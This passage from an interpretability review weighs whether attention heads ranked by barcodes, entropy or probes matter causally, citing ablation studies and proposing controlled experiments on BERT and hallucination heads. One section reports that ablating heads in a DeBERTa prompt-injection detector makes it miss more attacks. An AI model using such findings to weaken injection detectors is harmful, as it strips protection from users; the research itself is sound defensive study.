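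None of the barcode studies ran this test. Perez and Reinauer removed heads only from their classifier's input, Bazarova and colleagues varied only their detector, and AlMarri compared only predictions. *HalluZig* (2026), a topological hallucination detector, averages the attention patterns of all heads in a layer before building a graph, so it does not identify individual heads to ablate.

The nearest thing to an intervention guided by barcodes is in the blog post *Attention Sinks Play Topologically Important Roles in Current LLM Architecture*. Its author fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a penalty for changing the attention patterns of heads that the analysis had marked as "hubs":

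$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{topo}} = \lambda \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{hubs}} \big\lVert A_h^{\text{current}} - A_h^{\text{original}} \big\rVert_F$$

The double bars stand for the square root of the summed squared differences between the two patterns. Without the penalty, the training loss fell from about 4 to about 1, and the patterns drifted by more than 40 on the post's measure. With the penalty, the loss also reached about 1 and the drift stayed near 0, which is what the penalty enforces. The post reports no test of whether the protected model kept abilities that the unprotected one lost, so the experiment doesn't show that the model needs its hub heads.

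*Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) intervenes on components chosen by "neural topology", but there the term refers to a graph whose nodes are the model's neurons, not tokens. For the most strongly linked pair of neurons, the study replaced one neuron's activation with its partner's, with the negative of its partner's, or with random values. Using the negative reduced accuracy on questions about colour and counting the most, while using the partner's own activation reduced it little. This is evidence that a graph of a model's components can help to find influential ones, but not evidence about barcodes.

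The remaining evidence comes from scores that are not topological, but it is still relevant because barcodes may add little to simpler descriptions of attention. AlMarri compared a classifier trained on H0 features with one trained on four statistics per head: the entropy of the attention, the average weight that tokens put on themselves, the average largest weight, and the asymmetry between the two directions. The simple statistics did better on in-domain CoLA sentences, with a Matthews correlation of 0.639 against 0.585, and on out-of-domain sentences (0.508 against 0.438), although the confidence interval for the out-of-domain difference just includes zero. If such statistics predict causal importance poorly, there is little reason to expect barcodes to predict it much better.

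### Regulatory heads in Geneformer

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, by Ihor Kendiukhov, reports the most extensive ablations of heads chosen by their attention patterns. One model it studies, Geneformer, takes a cell's genes as tokens, so each attention pattern contains a weight for every pair of genes. Kendiukhov scored each of Geneformer's 324 heads (18 in each of 18 layers) by how well its weights recover the pairs in TRRUST, a database of known gene regulation. The score is not topological, but like a barcode it depends only on the attention pattern. The average AUROC was 0.58, and the top five heads scored between 0.70 and 0.75.

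A laboratory experiment turned down genes one at a time. For each of 280 of these genes, Kendiukhov used the attention weights between that gene and the others to predict which others would change their activity. The intact model had an average AUROC of 0.704. Zeroing the 5, 10, 20 or 50 highest-ranked heads gave 0.704, 0.704, 0.703 and 0.701, and none of these differences from the intact model was significant. Zeroing 20 random heads lowered the AUROC to 0.697. Making attention uniform in the top 5 or 10 heads also changed it little (0.704 and 0.703). Kendiukhov concludes that the "regulatory" heads are less causally important than random ones, and that the relevant computation is spread redundantly over the network.

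The comparison with random heads is less stable than those figures suggest:

| Heads zeroed | Fall in AUROC, highest-ranked heads | Fall in AUROC, random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

Ablating 50 heads reverses the order. The p-value for the 20 random heads is below 10⁻⁸, but it comes from comparing the 280 genes with and without the same 20 heads, so it shows that ablating this particular set shifts the AUROC, not that ablating a typical random set would. In an earlier round, ablating three random sets lowered the AUROC by 0.0007, 0.0004 and 0.0028.

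A more serious problem is that Kendiukhov computed the outcome from attention weights in the ablated model, not from Geneformer's own predictions. The weights apparently came from layer 13 (the layers run from 0 to 17), since the paper had fixed that layer in advance as its main one and the intact attention there gives an AUROC of 0.704, the same as the baseline for the ablations.

The pattern of results also points to layer 13. Attention in that layer depends only on the output of layers 0 to 12, so it can't be changed by ablating later layers or layer 13's own feedforward network, which runs after the attention. Kendiukhov reported an AUROC change of 0.0000 after zeroing all 18 heads in layer 14, and again after zeroing the feedforward networks in layers 13 to 15. Zeroing the feedforward network in layer 8 changed the AUROC by 0.0053. Redundancy could make such effects small, but it would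 rarely reduce them to zero at four decimal places.

If the outcome was read at layer 13, the comparison with random heads was also unfair. When whole layers were compared, layers 15 and 16 recovered TRRUST pairs best, so many of the top-ranked heads probably come too late for their ablation to affect the outcome. Of 20 heads drawn at random, on average about 14 would come from layers 0 to 12, where ablation could affect it. Ablating random heads may have done more damage only because those heads came earlier.

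Kendiukhov checked that the interventions affected the model by comparing its internal states and output logits with and without each intervention. The comparison used cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction. Making attention uniform in the ten top-ranked heads changed the logits 23 times as much as doing so in ten random heads.

| Intervention | Largest change in internal states | Change in logits | Change in AUROC |
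|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform attention, 10 top-ranked heads | 0.085 | 0.021 | 0.0002 |
| Feedforward networks zeroed, layers 13–15 | 0.190 | 0.012 | 0.0000 |
| Uniform attention, 10 random heads | 0.042 | 0.001 | 0.0032 |
| Feedforward network zeroed, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.001 | 0.0053 |

Kendiukhov takes this as confirmation that the null results reflect redundancy rather than ineffective interventions. But the interventions that changed the logits most changed the AUROC least, as one would expect if the AUROC came from a layer the interventions could not affect.

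The top-ranked heads had the larger effect on the only measure taken from the model's output. This does not show that they matter for gene regulation, because a cosine distance shows that the logits changed but not that any prediction became worse. Late heads may also change the logits more because fewer layers come after them. Kendiukhov acknowledges, too, that no positive control shows the method can recover a known causal relationship. The Geneformer heads are therefore a doubtful example of high predictive and low causal importance. Repeating the ablations and measuring their effect on Geneformer's prediction of masked genes would be much more informative.

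### Concentrated attention in TabPFN

Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the effect of ablation on the model's own numerical predictions. They measured the attention pattern by its entropy, which is again not topological and does not predict a label. They ablated every head in one of TabPFN's two kinds of attention, which has three heads in each of 18 layers, so they did not need a comparison with random heads.

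When the model had to predict ab + c from a, b and c, two first-layer heads had equally concentrated attention, but ablating them had very different effects. Ablating head 2, which had the larger effect, changed the prediction by 0.076 standard deviations. The same contrast appeared when the model had to predict the square of the sum of 50 numbers. First-layer heads 2 and 0 had similar normalised entropies (0.24 and 0.22), but only head 2 had a large effect (0.066).

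Low entropy sometimes coincided with a causal effect. On the first problem, head 2's attention was most concentrated in layer 6, which is also where copying its clean output into a corrupted run restored the prediction most. Because this did not hold everywhere, low entropy could be a reason to test a head's causal effect but could not replace the test.

Heads with recognizable attention patterns can have opposite effects. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examines many small transformers, some with heads whose attention follows a hierarchical structure in the input. Ablating heads that detect violations of this structure made the models follow the hierarchical rule less on unfamiliar data, while ablating heads that match signs made them follow it more. The researchers sorted the heads by which tokens attend to which, not by barcodes, and ablated only the attention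 patterns, replacing them with uniform attention or an average pattern.

### Probes and ablations in an astronomy model

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (Zhang, Bietti and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison of predictive and causal rankings. The model, AION-1, turns measurements of a galaxy into vectors. A small trained network uses these vectors to predict the galaxy's redshift, the stretching of its light that indicates its distance. The predictions reach an R² of 0.869 from brightness measurements alone and 0.931 with images added (1 would be perfect). Activation patching traced most of the benefit of the images to the first of 12 blocks, which contains 12 heads.

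Zhang and colleagues ranked these heads in three ways. They trained a linear probe on each head's output, they retrained a joint probe with one head missing, and they zeroed each head and measured the accuracy of the redshift predictions. None of the three scores is topological, and the probes use head outputs, not attention patterns. Two heads stood out:

| | Head 1 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|
| R² of a probe for the galaxy's spatial extent, this head alone | 0.767 (highest of 12) | 0.448 (lowest of 12) |
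| Loss in the joint probe's R² without this head | 0.120 | at most 0.006 |
| Loss in redshift R² when the head is zeroed | under 0.002 at every level of spatial extent | 0.052 |

Removing head 1 hardly changed the redshift predictions, even though it was also the best head for predicting redshift, with an R² of 0.697 against 0.594 for the next best. Its attention seemed suited to measuring spatial extent as well, because tokens inside the galaxy attended mostly to its bright regions and the main component of the head's output varied with distance from the centre. Zhang and colleagues also replaced the head's output with its output for another galaxy that had a similar redshift but a very different extent, and this too had a negligible effect.

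The second row matters for topological rankings because it shows that a ranking that accounts for redundancy in the classifier can still put first a head that the model does not need. Dropping a head and retraining is the usual way to penalize a feature that others duplicate, and head 1 passed that test by a wide margin.

The model does use spatial extent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each image with a compact blob of the same brightness, R² fell to 0.556, well below the result without images, and the loss was greatest for the most extended galaxies. But a probe could still recover spatial extent from the other eleven heads together, with an R² of 0.771, so the model could do without head 1's version. When Zhang and colleagues erased the linear direction for spatial extent from the whole block's output, the property was decodable again after the next block's attention. The erasure still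 lowered the R² of a later redshift probe by 0.054, compared with 0.011 for a control erasure with shuffled labels, so the recovered information did not fully replace what was erased.

Head 3 is the opposite case. Its probes ranked it in the middle for redshift and last for spatial extent, but zeroing it lowered R² by 0.052, while zeroing any other head in the block lowered it by no more than 0.003. Among the fifth of galaxies most obscured by dust, the loss from zeroing head 3 was 0.108. When the other eleven heads were fixed at their average outputs, so that only head 3 responded to the individual galaxy, R² was still 0.928.

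Head 3 did rank first for dust, although the probe's R² was only 0.264. A ranking would therefore have found the right head with dust as its label, but not with redshift, the quantity the model was predicting. What head 3 computes remains unknown. Zhang and colleagues tested four families of explanation, including corrections for dust in the Milky Way and for disagreements between the image and the brightness measurements, and found no support for any of them.

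### Rankings that ablation supports

In other studies, removing the selected heads has the expected effect. Many of these studies selected the heads using a score that already measures causal influence.

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked whether language models make the same mistakes as people in everyday reasoning, for example about which way someone faces after turning around. They changed each problem in two ways. Replacing *north* with *south* changes the abstract relation, while replacing *painting* with *mountain* changes only the content. They then patched each head's activation from the altered problem into the original one and measured the change in the logits of the two possible answers. They labeled a head abstraction-sensitive or content-sensitive if it responded mainly to the corresponding kind of change. This score is causal, unlike topological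 and other passive scores, which are computed without intervening on the model.

Zeroing the top content-sensitive heads in gemma-4-12b made the model's pattern of errors much less like that of people. The effect was clearly larger than that of zeroing the same number of random heads, averaged over five draws, and the result also held across 15 models. Linear probes also predicted human accuracy better from the content-sensitive heads' activations than from those of the abstraction-sensitive heads.

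Zeroing the abstraction-sensitive heads, by contrast, reduced similarity to human errors less than zeroing random heads did. The abstraction-sensitive heads had also been selected by patching, so even a causal score for the answer logits did not guarantee a large effect on similarity to human errors. Depth may also have contributed, since content-sensitive heads tended to lie in earlier layers than abstraction-sensitive ones, while the random heads came from anywhere in the model.

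*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination* (2026) is closer to TOHA's subject, though its score is again causal and not topological. It concerns models that receive contradictory images and text. The study scored each head by its effect on the likelihood of a hallucinated answer, then zeroed the top "driving" heads while five models wrote answers freely. Hallucinations became less frequent, while zeroing the same number of random heads, averaged over five draws, left the rate near its baseline. This result doesn't just repeat the selection step, because the study selected heads using the likelihood of given answers and tested them on freely written ones.

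The evidence for the influence score of Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026), in *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, is weaker. They examined a DeBERTa model (a relative of BERT) that detects prompt injection, text meant to make an AI system ignore its instructions. For head h in layer k, with output z, the score is

$$S_{k,h} = \langle w, z_{k,h}\rangle \cdot C_{k,h} \cdot \alpha_k$$

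where w is the direction that separates the logits of the two classes, C is the head's share of its layer's output, and α is the layer's share of the total. The first factor is close to the head's direct effect on the decision. Unlike a barcode score, S depends on the head's output and on the model's own logits.

Bouger and colleagues ablated the six heads with the highest scores on correctly detected attacks. The F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, fell by 0.014 to 0.898, and the model missed 257 more of roughly 10,000 attacks. Ablating heads ranked by the first factor alone or by the share C alone lowered F1 less (by 0.009 and 0.007). Ablating the six heads that dominated on correctly classified harmless texts mainly impaired attack detection. The model missed 138 more attacks but misclassified only nine more of about 20,000 harmless texts. For this group, ablating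 heads chosen with the simpler ranking by w did more damage than ablating those chosen with the full score.

Bouger and colleagues compare three rankings with one another, but not with six random heads, so it is hard to say whether an F1 loss of about 0.01 is large. They suggest that redundancy explains the modest effects, which is plausible but also needs testing.

Researchers have also ablated heads selected for social bias, the subject of the Wasserstein bias statistic. *Bias A-head?* (Yang et al., 2023, updated 2025) scores heads with established measures of stereotyping rather than barcodes. According to *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), masking the highest-scoring heads lowered measured bias with little loss of general performance. This result makes it plausible that some heads contribute to stereotyped output, but it does not show whether heads with unusual barcodes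 are among them.

*Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) compares three non-topological scores for finding biased attention heads in BERT, GPT-2 and smaller versions of both. It zeroes the top heads for some of the methods, but for its own it removes only a four-dimensional "bias subspace" from each selected head's output. The paper uses WinoBias both to rank the heads and as its main measure of bias, so lower bias on WinoBias after such an intervention would partly reflect how the heads were chosen. The study's second bias benchmark is a fairer test.

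### Passive scores that found important heads

A score computed without intervening on the model can still identify heads that matter. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studies how small Pythia language models learn to handle ambiguous words. In Pythia-14M, some heads in layer 3 began to attend strongly to the word that settles the meaning just as the model's performance on ambiguous words improved. Zeroing these heads lowered that performance. At one point in training, removing two of them together did far more damage than removing either one, so ablating heads only one at a time would have underestimated the importance of both.

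This score and a barcode both use only attention patterns, but only the score records how much attention goes to a particular word that the researchers already knew to be relevant.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) also starts from attention to particular tokens, identifying induction heads by their attention on repeated random text. It then places them in larger communities on a map of how a model's heads communicate. The map is a graph of heads rather than a barcode of attention patterns. In Pythia-2.8B, the relevant community has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads. Replacing their outputs with averages removed 97.1% of the model's gain from repetition, while doing the same to an equal number of heads drawn from the rest removed 2.9%.

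A random set with the same number of heads in each layer destroyed 90.5% of the gain, nearly as much as the community did. But the community was so large that 222 of the control heads had to come from it. In GPT-Neo, the damage depended on how the random sets were matched. They destroyed 63.5% of the gain when matched only for size and 97.1% when also matched for layer. With sets this large, a severe loss of performance may be weak evidence that the selection picked the right heads.

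### What separates agreement from disagreement?

None of the scores in the table is topological.

| Score | Model | Intervention | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery of known gene regulation (Kendiukhov) | Geneformer | Zeroing; uniform attention | Random heads | Almost no change in a measure computed from attention; larger change in the logits than with random heads |
| Attention entropy (Gupta and colleagues) | TabPFN | Ablation | Every head tested | Of two equally concentrated heads, only one matters |
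| Probes on head outputs (Zhang and colleagues) | AION-1 | Zeroing; swapping outputs between galaxies | All 12 heads in the block | The best head for probes has a negligible effect; another has by far the largest |
| Attention to a disambiguating word (*Start Making Sense(s)*) | Pythia-14M | Zeroing | Single heads and pairs | Performance falls, most when both heads are removed |
| Community around induction heads (*The Communication Map of a Transformer*) | Pythia-2.8B | Mean ablation | Random heads, matched for size or layer | 97.1% of the gain lost, against 2.9% or 90.5% |
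| Patching effect on answer logits (Studdiford and Lupyan) | gemma-4-12b | Zeroing | Five random sets | Content-sensitive heads matter more than random ones, abstraction-sensitive heads less |
| Effect on the likelihood of hallucinated answers (*Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*) | Five vision-language models | Zeroing | Five random sets | Hallucinations fall; random sets stay near the baseline |
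| Influence score (Bouger and colleagues) | DeBERTa | Ablation | Two other rankings | F1 falls by 0.014 or 0.009, depending on the group of heads |

The scores differ most obviously in how closely they already relate to the model's output. In the last three rows, the researchers selected heads by their effect on the output or their contribution to it. If ablating these heads changes the output, two related causal measures agree, which is useful but does not validate predictive rankings. The abstraction-sensitive heads show that even this agreement can fail for a different outcome.

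The passive scores that succeeded specify which tokens a head should attend to for a task the researchers already understood. Entropy describes only the general form of the attention, and a probe for spatial extent shows only that a property is present in a head's output. Barcodes are more like entropy, although they describe the attention in more detail.

This explanation is tentative because the studies also differ in their models, outcomes and controls, and in whether they removed one head or hundreds. Removing one head could have a weak effect because other heads perform the same function, and removing hundreds could have a strong effect because it damages the model generally. *Start Making Sense(s)* and the astronomy study come closest to contradicting each other on individual heads or pairs, but the first used attention in a small language model and the second used probes in a model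 of galaxies. To separate the effect of the score from these other differences, researchers would have to rank the same model's heads by several scores, including barcodes, and ablate them under the same conditions.

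## What experiment would show that a topologically flagged head matters?

This section proposes two experiments to test whether heads near the top of a topological ranking affect a stated behaviour more than comparable heads further down. One would examine heads in a BERT fine-tuned to judge acceptability, and the other would examine the heads that TOHA selects in a language model.

### BERT and its acceptability logit

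A BERT fine-tuned on CoLA outputs one logit for "acceptable" and one for "unacceptable". Write ℓ(x) for the first minus the second on sentence x. A good target behaviour is the gap between the average ℓ of the two classes:

$$D = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{acceptable}} \ell(x)\ -\ \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{unacceptable}} \ell(x), \qquad \text{causal importance of } h = D - D_{h}$$

where D_h is the gap when head h is ablated. The average margin of the right answer would be a worse choice. Suppose ablating some head lowers ℓ by 0.5 on every sentence. If 70% of the sentences are acceptable, the average margin falls by 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.2, although BERT separates the classes exactly as well as before. D stays the same. Real heads can behave a little like this. When Bouger and colleagues ablated the six top-scoring heads for attacks, their detector missed more attacks but also correctly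 passed 50 more harmless texts.

Researchers would have to divide the sentences into three parts, one for fine-tuning BERT, one for ranking the heads and one for the ablations. BERT may have memorized labels in the first part, which could make its attention patterns there unrepresentative. On the second part, they would score each head by Cherniavskii and colleagues' rule, the largest correlation between any of its features and the label, computed among sentences with the same number of tokens. They would record the ranking before ablating any heads.

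Ranking the heads a second time, with BERT's own prediction as the label instead of the linguists' judgement, would take almost no extra work. The predictions of Cherniavskii and colleagues' fine-tuned BERT matched the linguists' judgements on 83.1% of in-domain sentences. The two labels differ on the other 17%, so those sentences can show which label a head's barcode tracks.

To ablate a head, I would replace its output with its output on another sentence with the same number of tokens, which is more realistic than setting it to zero. Mean ablation can serve as a check. Testing all 144 heads one at a time on about 1,000 sentences takes roughly 150,000 runs of BERT. That is a small amount of compute, so there is little reason to test only the flagged heads. Huang ran a comparable experiment on GPT-2 small, including the off-target task, in 199 seconds on a single processor without a GPU.

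Before looking at D, researchers should check that the intervention works as intended. Huang compared a correct ablation with a common faulty one, which zeroes a slice of the layer's output after the heads have been mixed. The two ablations' effects had a correlation of 0.057 across heads, and their top-five lists had no head in common. Huang's code therefore first tests that the intervention changes only the requested head's values and that removing it restores the original output exactly. In BERT, the residual stream should also be unchanged before the ablated layer and changed after it.

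Kendiukhov's Geneformer experiments showed that a changed internal state is not enough to show that a head matters. The outcome must also be able to respond. Ablating all 12 heads in each layer in turn should clearly lower D for at least one layer. If it doesn't, a null result for the flagged heads can't tell us whether they matter.

Deleting a head's weights instead of replacing its output can also mislead, because a head attends almost uniformly when its query and key weights are zero. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found that pruning heads until 70% of the weights were gone cut average attention to the first token from 0.421 to 0.098. Barcodes recomputed after such pruning would show a large topological change caused by the deletion itself.

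### Choosing the comparison heads

Researchers would ablate the top k heads together for k = 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, and do the same with several other sets of k heads.

| Comparison set | Explanation it rules out if the flagged heads do more damage |
|---|---|
| Random heads | Any k heads would have done as much. |
| Random heads from the same layers | The ranking only finds influential layers. |
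| Heads from the same layers with similar output norms | The ranking only finds heads with large outputs. |
| Top heads by attention entropy or by attention to [SEP] | A simpler score would have done as well. |
| Bottom k heads of the topological ranking | The order of the ranking is irrelevant. |

Huang's control sets are a good model for the first two rows. The layer-matched sets had as many heads in each layer as the selected set, but contained none of the selected heads. With B random sets, of which b have an effect at least as large as the flagged set, the p-value is

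$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}$$

With 1,000 comparison sets, the p-value can be as low as 0.001. With five, the number several published ablation studies used, it cannot fall below 1/6. On new examples, Huang's five selected heads had about 14 times the average effect of random sets and eight times that of layer-matched sets. None of the 1,000 sets of either kind had as large an effect.

Huang got these control values without new ablation runs by averaging single-head effects that were already known. This averaging does not work for heads ablated together, because their joint effect can be much larger or smaller than the sum of their individual effects, so each control set needs its own run.

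Matching can fail for lack of heads. If eight of the top ten were in BERT's last layer, only four others would remain there to replace them. This is a realistic worry, since Perez and Reinauer's top heads were mostly in late layers. A regression over all the heads avoids the problem:

$$C_h = a_{\text{layer}(h)} + b\,\log\lVert z_h\rVert + c\,s_h + \text{error}$$

Here C_h is the head's causal importance, ‖z_h‖ is the average length of its output and s_h is its topological score. The coefficient c measures what the score adds once the layer and output norm are known. If c were near zero, the ranking would still be useful for finding heads with large outputs, although output norms are easier to compute than barcodes.

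I think the comparison with simple scores matters most. Since a strong sink largely determines a head's H0 bars, a barcode ranking and a ranking by [SEP] attention may pick many of the same heads. The experiment should therefore compare the heads that appear on only one of the two lists. Entropy also belongs among the controls, although Gupta and colleagues found it an unreliable guide by itself in TabPFN.

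Redundancy calls for two further tests. One groups heads whose barcodes are strongly correlated, ablates each group as a whole and computes

$$I(G_1,G_2) = C(G_1 \cup G_2) - C(G_1) - C(G_2)$$

A large positive I means that each group can partly replace the other. In the earlier example of a head and its backup, the separate drops were 0.5 and 0.2 and the joint drop was 2.2, so I was 1.5. But heads with similar barcodes may produce different outputs, so researchers should also try groups of heads with similar outputs.

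The other test is to keep only the flagged heads and replace the outputs of the other 134, which is what "pruning" would mean for BERT itself. If D fell sharply when BERT had only its top ten heads, BERT would differ from Perez and Reinauer's classifier, which did well with barcodes from ten. That result would not show that the ten are unimportant, since random sets of ten might do even worse.

### How much agreement would chance produce?

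With a causal score for every head, one can compare the two rankings directly. Suppose the ten heads with the best barcodes and the ten with the largest causal effects are unrelated. The number of heads on both lists then follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(j \text{ shared}) = \frac{\binom{10}{j}\binom{134}{10-j}}{\binom{144}{10}}, \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{10 \times 10}{144} = 0.69$$

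| Heads on both lists | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.475 | 0.380 | 0.122 | 0.023 |

Three shared heads would therefore be some evidence of a connection, but only if every head is equally likely to be on either list. If both rankings favour BERT's last three layers so strongly that both lists come entirely from those 36 heads, chance alone produces 2.8 shared heads on average, and three or more 58% of the time. Shuffling the scores within each layer gives a fairer baseline. In a model with 1,024 heads, two unrelated top-ten lists share 0.1 heads on average, and two or more about 0.4% of the time.

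Top-k overlap ignores every head below the cut-off. Spearman's rank correlation uses all the heads, and for two unrelated rankings of 144 heads its standard deviation is about 0.08. However, most single-head effects may be close to zero, which would make their order largely noise. Both measures are worth reporting, with the correlation computed for both signed and absolute effects, because a head that works against the right answer comes last in the signed ranking even if its effect is large.

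Noise in either ranking also limits how high the correlation can go. If r_b and r_c are the correlations between rankings computed on two separate halves of the data, for barcodes and causal effects respectively, then roughly

$$\rho_{\text{observed}} \approx \rho_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{r_b\, r_c}$$

Huang's causal ranking was very stable, with a correlation of 0.974 between two sets of 100 examples. If the same correlation for a barcode ranking were only 0.60, the measured correlation between the causal and barcode rankings would be about 0.76 even if the underlying rankings agreed perfectly.

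The 144 heads of one BERT are not independent observations. They were trained together, heads in the same layer read the same residual stream, and the gating experiments of Nam and colleagues showed that a head's contribution depends on which others are active. A p-value computed as if the heads were independent is therefore too small.

The remedy is to compute one correlation per model and treat the models as the sample. Suppose the correlations for five models are 0.10, 0.25, 0.18, 0.32 and 0.05. Their mean is 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.32. Pooling the 720 heads as if they were independent would give an interval from about 0.11 to 0.25, which is misleadingly narrow.

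Fine-tuning with different seeds can show whether the same heads recur, but the runs do not count as different models because they all start from the same pretrained BERT. Separately pretrained models are better evidence for a general claim. Their heads have no common numbering, so one compares the correlations instead of matching heads by number. The sample can be large if the models are small. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* compared the effects of ablation across 180 models with two or three layers.

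### Supported and unsupported answers

In the second design, a language model such as Mistral-7B receives a source text and a question. Researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to a supported answer s and an unsupported answer u, each divided by its length in tokens:

$$m = \frac{1}{|s|}\log P(s \mid \text{prompt}) - \frac{1}{|u|}\log P(u \mid \text{prompt})$$

The choice of u largely determines what the experiment tests. Take the source *The bridge opened in 1912 and was widened in 1921. The mayor declined to sign the repair bill.*

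| Question | Supported answer | Unsupported answer | What a fall in m after ablation would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the bridge open? | 1912 | 1934 | The heads favour words that occur in the source. |
| When did the bridge open? | 1912 | 1921 | The heads help to select the right item from the source. |
| What did the mayor do about the bill? | She refused to approve it | She agreed to approve it | The heads support faithfulness beyond copying. |

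Many of TOHA's heads are copying heads, so I expect the clearest effect on the first kind of pair. If the effect appeared only on those pairs, it would hardly justify calling the heads "hallucination-aware".

The ranking would come from one dataset and the answer pairs from another. Bazarova and colleagues similarly moved their detector, TOHA, between datasets, and for Mistral its performance barely changed between the two news-summarization datasets. TOHA also detected hallucinations well when limited to a single head, so the ablations should start at k = 1 and go up to k = 10, the most heads it uses.

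The controls are those of the BERT design, plus ablating strong copying heads that TOHA did not select. If ablating these heads lowers m just as much, researchers can use the copying score to find the relevant heads without labelled hallucinations or barcodes.

The final step would be to measure how often the model hallucinates when it writes freely with the heads ablated, because a preference between two prepared answers doesn't give that rate. Graders who don't know which heads were ablated would count unsupported statements. A model that writes worse overall will probably make more of them, so the experiment should also measure its performance on unrelated text. Ablating Huang's five heads did not clearly damage copying more, relative to arithmetic, than ablating random heads did (p = 0.078), and a larger run planned in advance weakened the evidence further (p = 0.274).

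### Changing the barcode while the output stays the same

Ablation can show that a head matters, but not that it matters because of the structure in its barcode. To show that, researchers have to rewrite the head's attention pattern.

One option is to change the pattern A by some Δ that leaves the head output alone. With T = VW_O, the projected value vectors, this requires

$$\Delta T = 0, \qquad \Delta \mathbf{1} = 0, \qquad A + \Delta \ge 0$$

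The second condition keeps the sum of each row at 1, and the third prevents negative weights. Suppose a token attends to p, q and r with weights 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and their values are the single numbers 0, 2 and 4. The output is 2.0, and it is still 2.0 if the weights change to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. But the token's strongest link drops from 0.8 to 0.4. If stronger links already join p, q and r, the token's bar grows from 0.2 to 0.6.

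Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, worked out when an attention pattern can change without changing the head's output. If a text has n tokens and the value vectors have d_v entries, each row of the pattern can move in at least n − d_v − 1 independent directions, until one of its weights reaches zero. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so at least one such direction is guaranteed once a text has 66 tokens. CoLA sentences have about 11 tokens, and at that length normally only one pattern produces a given head output. Researchers can then only look for a change that alters the output as little as possible.

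BERT's last layer is an exception, because researchers could rewrite every row except that of [CLS] there without affecting the classification.

Longer prompts leave more room to change a head's attention weights without changing its output. Mistral's value vectors have 128 entries, so a response token that can attend to 500 tokens has at least 371 independent directions in which its weights can change this way. If the head's output stays the same, so does the model's answer, and researchers don't need to run the model to check. They would instead measure how far the barcode can move. If they could give hallucinated responses the low divergence of grounded ones without altering any word probability, the divergence would be only a loose indicator of what the head contributes.

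Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) point out in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that computing a pattern from queries and keys restricts it further. The matrix of scores before softmax has a rank no higher than the length of the key vectors, so a head may be unable to produce some patterns that give the right output. This does not matter if researchers overwrite the pattern, but it does if they want to claim that the head could have produced it.

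Brunner and colleagues also define "effective attention", the part of A left after removing the component that T maps to zero. In BERT's middle layers, it no longer peaks on [SEP]. But its rows need not sum to 1, so it does not show how the weight on a sink limits the attention left for other tokens. Its entries can also be negative, which makes them awkward to convert into distances. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a projection that keeps every row a probability distribution. Recomputing the barcodes from these projected patterns would take little compute and would test whether a head's rank depends on parts of its attention that do not affect its output.

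### Searching for patterns with a chosen barcode

Finding a suitable pattern by hand is impractical for real texts, but barcodes are differentiable enough to use gradient descent instead. *Optimizing persistent homology based functions* (Carrière, Chazal and colleagues, 2020) shows that the simple derivative of the H0 bars carries over to barcodes in general. Each finite end of a bar has a derivative of 1 with respect to one edge's distance and 0 with respect to the others. The result covers symmetric distance matrices like those of attention graphs. It can fail where two distances are equal, because a small change may then alter which edge ends a bar. Under mild conditions, the paper's version of gradient descent still converges to a critical point, though not necessarily to the best solution.

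Brüel-Gabrielsson, Nelson and colleagues provide PyTorch code for this in *A Topology Layer for Machine Learning* (2019), and used it, among other things, to attack networks trained on persistence features. More recent work extends the approach to zigzag persistence, in which edges can be removed from the graph as well as added. The convergence guarantee does not hold there, but *A differentiability framework for zigzag persistent homology via linear interpolation* (2026) reports that the optimization works in practice.

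For attention, one would search over the scores S before softmax:

$$\min_{S}\ \big\lVert \mathrm{bars}(\mathrm{softmax}(S)) - b^{*} \big\rVert^2 + \mu\,\big\lVert (\mathrm{softmax}(S) - A)\,T \big\rVert^2$$

The target b\* could be the barcode of a sentence that has the same number of tokens but belongs to the other class. The second term penalizes changes to the head output, and softmax guarantees that every row is valid.

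Because the attention weights in each row must sum to 1, each step changes more than the derivatives of 0 and 1 suggest. Suppose a row has weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and only the first belongs to the spanning tree. Raising its score by a small δ increases its weight by 0.24δ and lowers the other two by 0.18δ and 0.06δ. The tree edge gets shorter as intended, but the head also attends less to two tokens unrelated to that bar.

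The optimizer cannot produce some barcodes. A row can contain only one weight above 0.5, so below a distance of 0.5 there is at most one edge per token. At those distances, each connected piece of the graph can therefore contain at most one loop.

### Changing the output while the barcode stays the same

The reverse intervention, which keeps a head's barcode but changes which words it draws on, is easier. In BERT, researchers can replace the head's attention matrix A with PAPᵀ, where P is a permutation matrix that relabels the words, and leave the value vectors where they were. The barcode is unchanged and every row still sums to 1. Keeping [CLS] and [SEP] in place preserves the total attention on each of them, so the intervention does not activate an inactive head.

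In a left-to-right model, relabelling can make a token attend to later ones, which is not allowed. Researchers could avoid this by shuffling the prompt weights within each response row, for example by swapping the weights on *1912* and *1921*. TOHA's score would stay the same, because its divergence does not depend on which prompt token receives a response token's largest weight, and researchers could see whether the model's answer changes.

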